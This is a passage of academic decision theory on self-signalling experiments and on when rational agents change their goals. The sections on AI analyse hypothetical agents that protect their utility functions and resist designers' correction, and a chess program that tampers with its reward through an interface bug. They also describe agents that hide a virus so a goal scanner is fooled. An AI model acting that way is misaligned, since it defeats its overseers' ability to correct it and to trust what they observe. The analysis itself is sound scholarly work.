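The model also needs a rule for what Ruth concludes from her choice. Prelec and Bodner consider two, and her Saturday can illustrate both. Suppose she isn't generous but thinks there is an even chance that she is. Helping is worth 2 to her if she is generous and −3 if she isn't, and declining is worth 0. Finding out that she is generous would be worth 8, finding out that she isn't would be worth 0, and λ is 1.

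Under the face-value rule, Ruth assumes that people choose only for ordinary satisfaction. Only a generous person would then help, so helping raises her credence that she is generous to 1 and declining lowers it to 0:

help: −3 + 8 × (1 − 0.5) = +1

decline: 0 + 8 × (0 − 0.5) = −4

She helps and wrongly concludes that she is generous. Prelec and Bodner call this pattern "normal self-deception" and think it may quite accurately describe people, who tend to rate themselves too highly.

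Under the rational rule, Ruth knows that people also act for the sake of good news. An ungenerous person would help too, so helping tells her nothing and her credence stays at 0.5. Declining would still give her away, because a generous person has even more reason to help:

help: −3 + 8 × (0.5 − 0.5) = −3

decline: 0 + 8 × (0 − 0.5) = −4

Ruth still helps, but only to avoid bad news about herself. Prelec and Bodner compare this to compulsive hand-washing, in which washing never proves that one's hands are clean but failing to wash proves that they are dirty. Ruth would have preferred not to be asked, and real people often seem to feel the same way. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment in which many people accepted a smaller sum of money to avoid deciding whether to share a larger one, although most of those who had to decide shared some of it.

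If good news were worth only 4, a third of ungenerous people would help. Three-quarters of helpers would then be generous, so helping would raise Ruth's credence that she is generous to 0.75. An ungenerous person would be indifferent between helping and declining, since both would score −2. Two-thirds of all people would help and end up with a credence of 0.75, and the other third would decline and end up at 0, so the average would still be 0.5. Under the rational rule, self-signalling can't improve people's opinions of themselves on average.

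### Do people signal to themselves?

The best-known evidence comes from Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984). They asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear, before and after exercise. Before the second attempt, they told the students about an inborn heart condition that shortened lives. Some students heard that people with the condition tolerated cold better after exercise, and others heard the opposite. Most students' tolerance then changed in the direction that suggested a healthy heart, although how long they held on couldn't affect whether they had the condition.

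Most of the students were unaware that they had tried to influence the result. The philosopher Alfred Mele suggests that wanting a healthy heart could have made them both try harder and believe they weren't trying, without intending to deceive themselves. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, reply that whatever shifted a student's tolerance had to register what that tolerance would otherwise have been. That is plausible, but registering something doesn't require a belief about it.

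A later experiment, reported in *Effort denial in self-deception*, came close to repeating the result. Women changed how much pain they tolerated when their tolerance supposedly indicated the future quality of their skin, but their reports of how hard they had tried changed in the opposite direction. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) ran four experiments in which speed at tracking dots supposedly indicated either high or low intelligence. People deceived themselves only when the feedback about their speed used vague terms instead of precise values. Vagueness may have made it easier for them to treat their actions as something they merely observed.

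Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested whether people would deceive themselves repeatedly, and at some cost. They showed 100 Korean characters to 85 Princeton students who knew no Korean, and asked them to classify each character as more "male-like" or more "female-like". An answer earned 2 cents if it matched the majority opinion of an earlier group. The students then went through the same characters in a new order, but had to guess each character's gender before it appeared and classify it afterwards. Correct guesses and correct classifications each earned 2 cents. A $40 bonus also went to the three best classifiers in one group of students and to the three best guessers in the other.

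A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could classify it as male and feel that the guess had been right. This did not make the guess correct, and it reduced the student's chance of earning money from the classification. If students were just inconsistent, they would have changed their original answers away from their guesses about as often as towards them.

| Bonus for | Changed answer to match the guess | Changed answer away from the guess | Difference |
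|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate classification | 18.3% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Accurate guessing | 23.4% | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

The bias was statistically significant for 53% of individual students when the bonus rewarded classification and for 73% when it rewarded guessing. The 30 most biased students were the most accurate at first, at 66.2%, but their accuracy fell to 62.8% in the second round. At 2 cents a character, that drop cost each of them about 7 cents and, if the bonus was for classification, reduced their chance of getting it.

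The bonus seems to have affected how much the students deceived themselves, but wanting good news may not explain the whole difference. A guess can influence what people see even if they don't care whether it is right, and a bonus for accurate classification gives them a reason to look more carefully. The news was also about their chance of winning money rather than their values.

The experiments that Bénabou and Henkel review provide more direct evidence about values. Researchers offered Pakistani men a bonus worth about a fifth of a day's wage for anonymously ticking a box expressing gratitude to the American government. Between a quarter and a third refused. Fewer refused when their answers would be public, so the men who turned down the money in private weren't just worried about being found out.

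Other experiments found no effect. In van der Weele and von Siemens (2020), *Bracelets of pride and guilt?*, some participants had an incentive to wear a bracelet that would remind them how they had behaved. The reminder should have made behaving well more valuable as a signal, but the experiments found no evidence of self-signalling. Bénabou and Henkel also describe an experiment by Zachary Grossman in which people divided money between themselves and someone else. Generosity was a cheaper signal when their decision had only a one-in-three chance of taking effect, but people were not significantly more generous in that case.

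So people don't always signal more when they give up little to do it, and the cause of the positive results is also disputed. Wolff (2025) argues in *Self-Image, Self-Signaling, and the Socially Adapted Mind* that what looks like self-signalling in a laboratory is a concern for reputation carried over from ordinary life. That could also explain the Pakistani results, because a habit of refusing to thank a disliked government could persist when nobody is watching.

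People may also treat their own choices as evidence about other people. Prelec and Bodner call this "magical" self-signalling and give the example of someone who votes and takes this as a sign that others like her will vote. Cashman and Prelec, in *Causality and Self-Signaling in Economic Games*, looked for similar reasoning in games that several people played together in real time. Cashman's 2020 thesis of the same title reports that the order of play affected what people did even when no information passed between them. Players' estimates of what their own partners had done also differed systematically from their estimates of what players in general had done. Cashman and Prelec think that self-signalling could explain both results if people also limit the direction in time of their inferences. The games are suggestive, but they bear more on beliefs about partners than on beliefs about oneself.

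### Being generous, believing it and becoming so

Evidence that people signal to themselves doesn't show that they have good reason to. Luc Bovens compares the self-signaling model to prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities without recommending that they do so. He then asks, in his reply to Prelec, what a rational agent should do.

A Calvinist believes that God has already chosen whom to save and that nothing she does can change this. *Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View* (Prelec, 2011) discusses Max Weber's explanation of why such people work so hard at being good, which is that good works can relieve the fear of damnation even though they can't bring about salvation.

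In *A Response to Prelec*, Bovens assigns a value of 5/6 to being among the chosen and a further 1/6 to a pleasant sin, whether or not the sinner is chosen. If nearly everyone who abstains is among the chosen and hardly anyone who sins is, abstainers can expect about 5/6 and sinners about 1/6. But sinning gives a chosen person 1 rather than 5/6, and anyone else 1/6 rather than 0. It is better by 1/6 in both cases, just as taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Bovens concludes that the Calvinist should sin if nothing else is at stake.

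An act that would show something about oneself usually also has effects that matter. The Calvinist may lose her peace of mind if she sins, and someone trying to give up smoking may lose some of her resolve after a single cigarette. Bovens points out that these are effects of the act, so a rational agent should take them into account.

Ruth's decision also depends on what she wants. She might want to be generous, to believe that she is generous or to become generous. Suppose each would be worth 8 to her, that she isn't generous now, and that helping has an ordinary utility of −3. Suppose also that she takes her acts at face value, and that one Saturday's practice would raise her chance of being generous next year by 5 percentage points.

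| What Ruth wants | What helping would change | Helping minus declining, under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| To be generous now | Nothing, since her present values are already settled | −3 |
| To believe that she is generous | Her credence would be 1 instead of 0 | −3 + 8 = +5 |
| To become generous | Her chance of being generous next year would be 0.05 higher | −3 + 0.4 = −2.6 |

EDT would also give +5 if she wanted to be generous now, because her probability of being generous is 1 given that she helps and 0 given that she declines. The formula for diagnostic utility can therefore represent two different motives. If V(θ) measures how good it would be to have a disposition, adding diagnostic utility treats an act that is evidence of the disposition as if it helped cause it. But V(θ) can instead measure the pleasure of believing that one has the disposition, which CDT can count like any other effect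 of the act. Prelec and Bodner mean this pleasure, since they define V(θ) by how a person would feel on learning their disposition.

(Mijović-Prelec and Prelec distinguish their model from EDT in another way, by observing that a person's real disposition θ° doesn't appear in EDT's formula. But Demski's robots could follow EDT and still score outcomes by their real utility functions, so the difference between being and believing seems more important.)

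The same distinction applies to the robot that gave up 10 units to avoid discovering that it was a smoke-lover. Abstaining would have spared it some real distress if it had disliked knowing that it was a smoke-lover, rather than being one.

Practice might also change Ruth's values. In the example, one Saturday would change them too little to justify helping, but a year of Saturdays might make generosity a habit and helping less of a chore. If practice does change her values, CDT counts the change, though whether she should want it is a separate question. Practice can make her more generous whatever she thinks of her motives, even if she knows she is helping for the practice.

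### Can the belief survive knowing why one acted?

Ruth gets the +5 for believing only if her own behaviour impresses her. If she knows that she helped in order to be impressed, it probably won't. CDT must use the belief she would actually have after helping, which depends on what she would know by then.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec report that a significant minority of the students in the cold-water experiment admitted afterwards that they had tried to influence the test, and that these students were pessimistic about their hearts. In the experiment with Korean characters, the moderately biased students confirmed their guesses 63% of the time and felt more confident after doing so. The most biased students confirmed theirs 76% of the time but gained no confidence. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that 76% seemed too good to be true to students who knew that they were guessing at random, but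 they didn't measure the students' awareness directly.

Under the rational rule, Ruth expects to learn nothing from helping, and helping still beats declining, −3 to −4. But this comparison doesn't show that CDT should recommend helping if she is fully aware of her motives. To make the comparison herself, she would need to know that helping has an ordinary utility of −3, which is true only if she isn't generous. Once she knew that, she couldn't get any more bad news from declining, and helping would just lower her utility by 3. As in the tickle defence, she would already have learned from her feelings what she would otherwise have learned from her act.

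Averaging over the two values Ruth might have wouldn't help, because generous and ungenerous people would then choose alike, as the robots did. The rational version of the model depends on dividing Ruth into a part that responds to how unpleasant helping would be and a part that judges her by what she does. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec call these the actor and the interpreter. This division may describe people well, but Ruth can't use the model's calculation as conscious advice without removing the ignorance it assumes.

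An act can be good evidence even when it is done for the sake of that evidence. Prelec describes a smoker who will either never smoke again after today or smoke for the rest of her life. She knows which, but only unconsciously. Believing that she will never smoke again would be worth 2 to her. Today's cigarette is worth 1 if she is about to stop for good and 3 if she isn't, because people who will go on smoking have stronger cravings. She therefore abstains if she is about to stop, since the good news is worth more to her than the cigarette, and smokes if she isn't.

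Abstaining therefore shows that she is about to stop, even though she abstained to get good news. It shows this only because she cares about the news. Without that motive, she would smoke whether or not she was about to stop, and she would learn nothing from her choice.

Knowing that someone acts to get good news about herself doesn't always stop her act from being evidence. The smoker's abstaining is still equally strong evidence, because people who will go on smoking wouldn't abstain for the same reward. Ruth's helping is no evidence if good news is worth 8, because everyone would then help, but it is still some evidence, though weaker, if good news is worth 4.

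### Self-signalling as self-control

Self-signalling may be most useful to people whose choices matter a great deal together but hardly at all one by one. Eating one biscuit has almost no effect on a dieter's weight, so her long-term goals give her almost no reason to refuse it. But if refusing makes her feel that she is a disciplined person, she gets a reward straight away.

Prelec and Bodner develop the idea with two men, Tom and Harry, who are each tempted by a casual affair. The strength of the temptation is the sum of a lasting inclination and the chemistry of the occasion, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Neither man can tell how much of his temptation comes from each source. Tom doesn't want to be the sort of person who has the inclination. Harry doesn't mind having it, but he wants to believe that he will seldom act on it.

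Suppose that an affair has other costs worth 2/3, and that λ is 1. Without diagnostic utility, each man would give in whenever his temptation was above 2/3, which would happen on 78% of occasions. With diagnostic utility, the threshold rises to 1, and both men give in on only half of occasions. At that threshold, Tom would estimate his inclination at 1/3 if he abstained and 2/3 if he gave in. Abstaining is therefore worth an extra 1/3 to him, which equals the amount by which a temptation of 1 exceeds the other costs. The calculation is the same for Harry, because with a threshold of 1 his long-run chance of giving in equals his inclination.

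Tom's estimate of his inclination still averages 1/2, so his self-restraint hasn't improved his opinion of himself. Harry does get what he wanted, because he correctly expects to have fewer affairs. This is the strongest case for self-signalling, because it makes Harry's good opinion of his future conduct true without requiring him to be wrong about why he abstains.

In the model, the improvement comes from Harry's lasting concern about what his choices reveal, not from tonight's abstention, because each man's inclination is fixed and he has forgotten his earlier choices by the next occasion. Under CDT, the only benefit he can credit to abstaining tonight is the relief he will feel, but that relief is enough to make abstaining the better choice. If abstaining also gives him more confidence in his willpower, and that confidence helps him resist next time, CDT counts that benefit too. Bénabou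 and Henkel review models in which confidence acts as a commitment device for people with weak wills.

The same concern can also work against a person's interests. Someone might benefit from joining a dating service but refuse because joining would feel like admitting failure. Prelec and Bodner note that such a person would need willpower to overcome their diagnostic motives. Bénabou and Henkel describe "identity traps", in which people keep investing in a career, a religion or a cause to confirm that it matters to them, and end up worse off.

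### Self-signalling as self-deception

The cold-water students had no such benefit. Holding on longer because one wants a healthy heart gives no information about one's heart, so the students could take comfort from it only if they didn't notice what they were doing. Someone who reassured herself this way about a real illness might also put off seeing a doctor.

Under CDT, the falsity of a belief doesn't itself count against it. Any pleasure the belief gives counts in its favour, but its other effects count too. Suppose Ruth has persuaded herself that she is generous, and promises to help on two more Saturdays because she expects to enjoy them. She will lose 3 each time, or 6 in all, which is more than the 5 she gained by helping her neighbour instead of declining. Thinking well of oneself may also make one behave worse. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment in which people who had merely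 imagined doing something for the environment were afterwards more likely to take money from a common pool.

Ruth could even rationally deceive herself on purpose. Suppose she expects that next year she will remember helping her neighbour but not why she did it. She can then help today so that her later self will think she is generous, much as she might try to impress a stranger. Her later self's belief is an effect of helping, so CDT counts the pleasure it will bring, and helping can be rational if she values that pleasure enough. In Bénabou and Henkel's account of self-signalling, too, people can learn about themselves from their past acts only if they have lost track of their original motives.

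Self-signalling can also get in the way of the values it is supposed to express. In another experiment that Bénabou and Henkel describe, German students could anonymously click on the statement "I support the destruction of the environment". The students understood that clicking would do nothing except send €15 to a charity for children with cancer, but 40% refused. Under CDT, a student has reason to refuse if clicking would distress her and she cares more about avoiding that distress than about the donation. Wanting to be someone who cares about the environment gives her no reason to refuse, because clicking wouldn't make her care about it less.

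## When does a causal agent have reason to change its own goals?

Some acts change a person's goals, unlike a student's click on a statement about the environment. Ruth's friend, for example, offered her training that would reliably make her care about company. Suppose for now that Ruth knows she values solitude. Under CDT, she should take the training only if its effects would be better than those of refusing. The training's effects include her having different values next year and acting on them. But she has to judge these effects by her current values, because CDT scores outcomes with the utility function the agent has when choosing.

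Suppose, as before, that Ruth values a quiet evening at 6 and a party at 4. After the training, she would spend her evenings at parties and value each one at 9. By her present utility function, a party is still worth only 4, so the training would leave her worse off by 2 an evening. The 9 would matter if she wanted only to be satisfied, whatever satisfied her. But then satisfaction would be her ultimate goal, and the training would change only how she achieved it.

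Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) state in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off according to its current one. They imagine a program that cares only about how many paperclips exist and is considering whether to care about thumbtacks instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would exist under each. If it cared about thumbtacks, it would make fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

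### Omohundro's exceptions

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions for this reason. When Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, presented the paper, he gave the example of an agent that loves books until someone malicious gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against everything it had wanted. He also listed three exceptions, all of which arise because an agent's utility function is physically stored somewhere and can have effects of its own:

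1. The agent may care about the stored function itself. Suppose its utility is the total future time for which the function stored inside it has the value zero. It does best by overwriting that function with zero.
2. Storing the function may take up a lot of space. The agent may then benefit from deleting parts that it never expects to use.
3. The agent may want to make a threat credible. If it starts to value revenge, even costly revenge, and shows this to an opponent, the opponent may decide not to attack.

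Omohundro thinks the first two are unlikely to matter much. He credits the third to Carl Shulman. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds cases where the agent is under pressure. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products. A system that has lost a war might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction, and a criminal system might agree to value obeying the law if the alternative was prison. All these systems apply the present-values test and accept the change because refusing would be even worse for their present goals.

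An agent doesn't need to change its goals when it learns a fact that bears on them. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. If it proves the conjecture, it can keep the same utility function, which already covers both possibilities. Its only reason to delete the unused half would be to save memory.

Miller and colleagues also raise a puzzle about the test. If changing its goals would get an agent better results, judged by its present values, it would presumably do so by changing how the agent behaves. So why doesn't the agent just behave that way and keep its goals? They answer that sometimes another agent responds to the goals themselves. In their example, a villain with a scanner that reads utility functions threatens to shoot you, and then destroy everything you value, unless you change your utility function.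 No change in your behaviour will satisfy him. They conclude that an agent will usually have reason to change its goals only if it cares how others treat it and those others can at least partly observe its goals.

A series of such changes can end badly even if each one passes the test. Suppose the paperclip program forms an alliance with a program that values only thumbtacks, and to build trust both decide to value the two products equally. They then meet a powerful third program that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They calculate that the extra thumbtacks would more than make up for the lost paperclips, so they agree. In two steps, the first program has agreed to rid the universe of paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that at the first step it should also have acquired a strong aversion to any later change that would be bad by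 its original goals.

### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove some theorems about when agents alter themselves. In their model, an agent at each step chooses an ordinary action and also the utility function it will have at the next step. It can always choose to keep the one it has. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less:

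total utility = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the utilities of successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Which utility function scores a later step? | Whose choices does the agent expect? |
|---|---|---|
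| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Those of its present policy |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Those of its present policy |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Those of the policy it will have by then |

They illustrate the difference with a program that plays chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it type in a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. They give no figures, but suppose that γ is 0.9, so that a utility of x at every step adds up to x / (1 − 0.9), or 10x. If the program plays well, it averages 0.5 a step by its original utility function. If it uses the command, it will have no reason to play well and will average 0.1 by that function. Counting from the step after the change, the scores are:

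| Agent | Use the command | Keep its utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 1 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that always setting its utility to 1 is an optimal policy for such an agent, because it achieves the maximum score of 1 / (1 − γ). The result also holds if the agent correctly predicts how the change will affect its later choices.

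The ignorant agent is indifferent to using the command because it doesn't realise that the command would affect how it plays. A theorem shows that, for this kind of agent, two policies have the same value if they differ only in how they modify the agent. The agent might therefore use the command, or damage its own circuits, by accident.

The realistic agent does not change its goal. If its first policy is optimal, every action it later takes is as good, by its original utility function, as the one its first policy would have taken. It may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster, and a later policy may be bad for situations that never arise. An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, whereas this theorem covers all optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues admit it is nearly tautological that realistic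 agents do well by their original utility functions, since they maximise those functions.

A causal agent is a realistic agent if it knows its values and understands how changing them would affect its later choices. The theorem doesn't contradict Omohundro's exceptions, because it assumes that neither the agent's utility nor anything it observes depends on how it has modified itself. The assumption about utility fails when an agent cares about its own stored utility function, and the assumption about observations fails when an agent's opponents can see that it now values revenge.

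The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and that nobody else can modify it. The chess program could still cheat without changing its goal. If its goal is to receive the reward for winning, it could tamper with the interface so that the reward arrives whether or not it wins. And if its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it.

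### Rewards for having a goal

Some rewards depend on what an agent wants. The forum post *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* gives an example in which your mother takes you out to lunch and offers to pay if you make yourself so repelled by eating animals that you become a vegetarian. You can't just pretend, because she can tell when you are lying. The post assumes that you can change yourself in this way but would rather pay for your own lunch and keep eating meat.

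Under CDT, her offer gives you a reason to change your goals, because the change would cause her to provide what she offered. Suppose the lunch is worth 20 to you, and a lifetime of meals with meat is worth 500 more than a lifetime without it. Accepting has a net value of 20 − 500 = −480, so you should refuse, even though you wouldn't miss meat afterwards. If she offered you something worth 600, you should accept.

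Some people would also consider the new desire bad in itself. The post's author wouldn't want to want to kill people, even if God promised to step in before any attempt. Someone who feels this way cares directly about her own goals, as in the first of Omohundro's exceptions, but here that gives her a reason not to change them.

Now suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans the agent's goals for an aversion to taking the thousand dollars in the transparent box. If the scan detects this aversion, the predictor puts a million dollars in the opaque box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The scan is right 99% of the time, whether or not the agent has the aversion. She currently cares only about money, but a free treatment would give her a lasting aversion strong enough that she would leave the thousand dollars behind.

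Before the scan, the treatment would affect what the scanner finds. In dollars, which are all she cares about now:

U(change) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

U(don't change) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

She should have the treatment, and should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. EDT gave the same figures for the original problem. CDT gives them here because the treatment would probably cause the million to be in the box, whereas taking only one box in the original problem had no effect on whether it was there.

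After the scan, the treatment can't affect what is in the box. It would only cost her $1,000, as taking one box does in the original problem.

Being disposed to have the treatment anyway could still be good news. Suppose that 5% of people without the aversion have a certain temperament, and that the scanner wrongly detects the aversion in a fifth of them but never in the other 95%. Its error rate for people without the aversion is then 1%. Suppose also that only people with this temperament find the treatment tempting after the scan. If she notices that she is tempted, her credence that she will find the million should rise from 0.01 to 0.2. She can use this evidence under CDT, just as Ruth could use her inclination to decline an invitation. But the treatment now scores 200,000 and going without it scores 201,000, so going without it is still better by $1,000.

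Ruth's inclination changed what she should do because the retreat would benefit her only if she valued solitude. The treatment, by contrast, costs this agent $1,000 whether or not the million is there. If the agent hadn't noticed the temptation, evidential decision theory (EDT) could have recommended the treatment as evidence that she had the lucky temperament. But the treatment wouldn't give her that temperament or change what the scanner had already found.

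She may not know whether the scan has happened. If s is her credence that it is still to come, the treatment is worth having as long as

979,000s > 1,000(1 − s)

which is true whenever s is above 1/980, or about one in a thousand.

She would do best by her present goals if she had the aversion during the scan and lost it straight afterwards, which would be worth $991,000. That won't work if the scanner can tell that the aversion is temporary. She would also have to arrange its removal in advance, since she wouldn't want to lose it once she had it. Miller and colleagues expect agents to try such tricks, for example by hiding a virus that will later restore their old utility function, and expect others to watch for this.

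### What a causal agent turns itself into

A predictor might instead examine how an agent makes decisions. An agent who cares about money could then keep that goal and adopt a different decision rule. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) works out which rule a CDT agent would choose for itself.

In the first example, an agent is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent can modify itself before it is copied, and each copy can modify itself afterwards.

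Before the agent is copied, its choice affects both players. If it makes itself cooperate, its copy will cooperate too and the agent will get 2. If it stays as it is, both will defect and it will get 1. So under CDT it should change. An agent that waits until after the copying has the same goals, but its choice affects only one player. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, then cooperating scores 2p and defecting scores 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. It should therefore defect, and has no reason to make itself cooperate.

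According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that can modify itself at time t will make itself choose, from then on, whatever would have been best given the causal relationships at t. It will therefore do well in any Newcomb problem that begins after t. An agent that modifies itself on Monday will take only one box if the predictor examines it on Wednesday, but will take both if the predictor examined it on Sunday.

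An agent may be unable to affect a prediction about its behavior even before anyone has made it. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail case, a researcher has obtained a wealthy AI system's original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million to disarm it. He is risk-averse and will release the virus only if the code convinces him that the system will pay. The system has a chance to modify itself after he has taken the code but before he decides whether to release the virus.

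Under CDT, the system should not make itself unable to pay, because the researcher's prediction depends on the old code, which the system can no longer change. If he expects payment, he will release the virus, and the system will lose $150 million if it has modified itself and $100 million if it hasn't. If he expects a refusal, he won't release the virus, and the modification makes no difference. If the system is sure that he will expect payment, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the modification.

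Soares and Fallenstein think this shows that CDT is a poor theory of good decisions. The researcher predicts the system's choice by working out what a copy of it would do in the same situation, so if the system would protect itself, he would foresee this and leave it alone. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that lets the system choose as if it were deciding for both itself and the copy.

A causal theorist can answer that the system controls only one of them. Schwarz makes a similar point in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* about two people who both defect. Each would have been better off if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about, so that fact is irrelevant to what either should have done. The system's builders, however, write the code before anyone can steal it, so under CDT they should respond to the vulnerability by building a system that will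 refuse to pay.

### Is it rational to act on a disposition that was worth acquiring?

If the agent in the scanning case has the treatment in time, she can rationally leave the $1,000 behind. She now hates the idea of taking it, so leaving it is best by the values she has when she chooses. It is less clear what is rational for an agent that still cares only about money but has adopted a new decision rule. Adopting the rule was rational, but following it may not be when doing so costs $1,000.

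*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a common assumption there that it is rational to act on whatever dispositions one would wish to have. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of Rachel, who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Irene, who takes one. Rachel envies Irene only for her choice, and Yudkowsky holds that rational people never envy someone for their choice alone.

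Gibbard, Harper and Lewis, who all favoured taking both boxes, thought that Rachel had chosen rationally. As with the robot Hal, a predictor that rewards irrationality can make it worth becoming irrational before the prediction is made, but the choice itself is still irrational. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (2024) takes the related view that people who miss out on riches in such cases may look absurd but are not therefore irrational.

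*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) provides the standard test case. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

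Suppose you would pay $5,000 to avoid the illness. By tomorrow afternoon the money will either have been paid or not, and drinking will only make you $5,000 worse off, so under CDT you shouldn't drink. But if you know tonight that you won't drink, it is hard to see how you can intend to. Kavka thinks that you can't, or only with great difficulty, because an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. The money gives you a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* puts the obstacle in terms of motives: you can't intend to do something if you believe that, when the time comes, you will have no motive that could explain your doing it.

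In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that you can intend to drink the toxin, and that you should then drink it. He starts with two farmers whose crops will ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they helped each other than if they worked alone. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so he will have nothing to gain by returning the favour. If he is rational in the usual sense, his neighbour will foresee that he won't help and will refuse to help him. He can't sincerely assure his neighbour that he will help, because he knows he will have no reason to do so.

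Gauthier thinks this shows that the usual account of rationality is wrong. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the opportunities it creates and the acts it selects. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating selects it. A farmer who keeps his assurances gets help with his harvest, so he deliberates rationally and should return the help. To exclude foolish promises, Gauthier adds that one should honour a commitment only if one still expects to end up better off than if one had made no commitment.

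The plan to drink the toxin passes this test, because someone who forms the intention and then drinks ends up $995,000 better off than someone who never formed it. Gauthier also imagines that you could have yourself strapped to a couch overnight with a tube in your mouth, so that the toxin would flow at eight in the morning whatever you wanted. If the billionaire accepted this as an intention, the million would be worth a miserable night. Gauthier says it is surely better, then, to make up your mind to drink and spend the night in comfort.

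The couch example shows that it would be worth making sure tonight that you will swallow the toxin tomorrow. Gauthier's opponents can accept this, because someone strapped to a couch isn't free to choose in the morning. They deny that you would have any reason to swallow the toxin if you were free to choose then.

Parfit (2001) argues in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In an example he borrows from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to start killing your children unless you open your safe. You take a drug that makes you temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees you take it, realizes that threats are now useless. Before he leaves, the drug makes you burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them. Burning them has no good effects, because the robber is already convinced. On Gauthier's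 view, the act is rational simply because it results from a disposition that it was in your interests to have, but Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

His other main example concerns two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb, and the other protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. The threatener then carelessly threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat and die. He later held that one should act on a disposition only if one can still believe that acquiring it made one's life go better.

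Parfit replies by supposing that the disposition saved the man's life some time ago. Acquiring it made his life go better, so apparently he should still refuse to hand over the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier could avoid this result by saying that a disposition must be useful when one acts on it, but he would then lose his argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people make agreements, but it may no longer be useful when they have to carry them out.

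The test in *Assure and Threaten* seems open to the same objection, because it too compares your whole life with the life you would have had without the commitment. The million you received this morning can then count in favour of drinking the toxin this afternoon, although refusing won't take the money away.

Gauthier also argued, in discussing nuclear deterrence, that if it is rational to adopt a policy, one can't consistently call the acts it requires irrational. Parfit reports that Lewis had rejected this, accepting that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack but denying that it would be rational to retaliate. Parfit adds that the policy's success doesn't depend on the harmful act. The agent wins the million by intending to drink, and drinking is just an unwelcome side effect of having that intention.

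This seems to be what CDT recommends, and it doesn't depend on the details of Gauthier's view. But it leaves the causal agent poorer, because she may be unable to intend to drink as long as she believes that drinking would be irrational. Parfit accepts that believing Gauthier's view might be in her interests, but denies that this would make the view true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that acts are rational only when done by someone named Bertie who is wearing a pink bow tie, that belief would also be in their interests.

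### When changing the decision rule isn't enough

You can avoid this dispute by changing your goals. If, before midnight, you came to care deeply about carrying out your intentions for its own sake, you would have a reason to drink the toxin. You could then intend to drink it, and drinking it would be best by the values you had at the time. Kavka mentions people who take such pride in keeping promises to themselves that they could win the million. Gauthier, Parfit and a causal decision theorist could all agree that such a person should drink. By your present values, the change would be worth $995,000, minus any losses from carrying out other intentions you would otherwise have dropped.

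MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, calls cases like these "paradoxical choice situations", because an agent's preferences or intentions affect how other people treat her. He thinks she can rationally revise her preferences in response. But people can't usually start wanting something just because wanting it would benefit them, and the billionaire's contract might exclude any method that would work.

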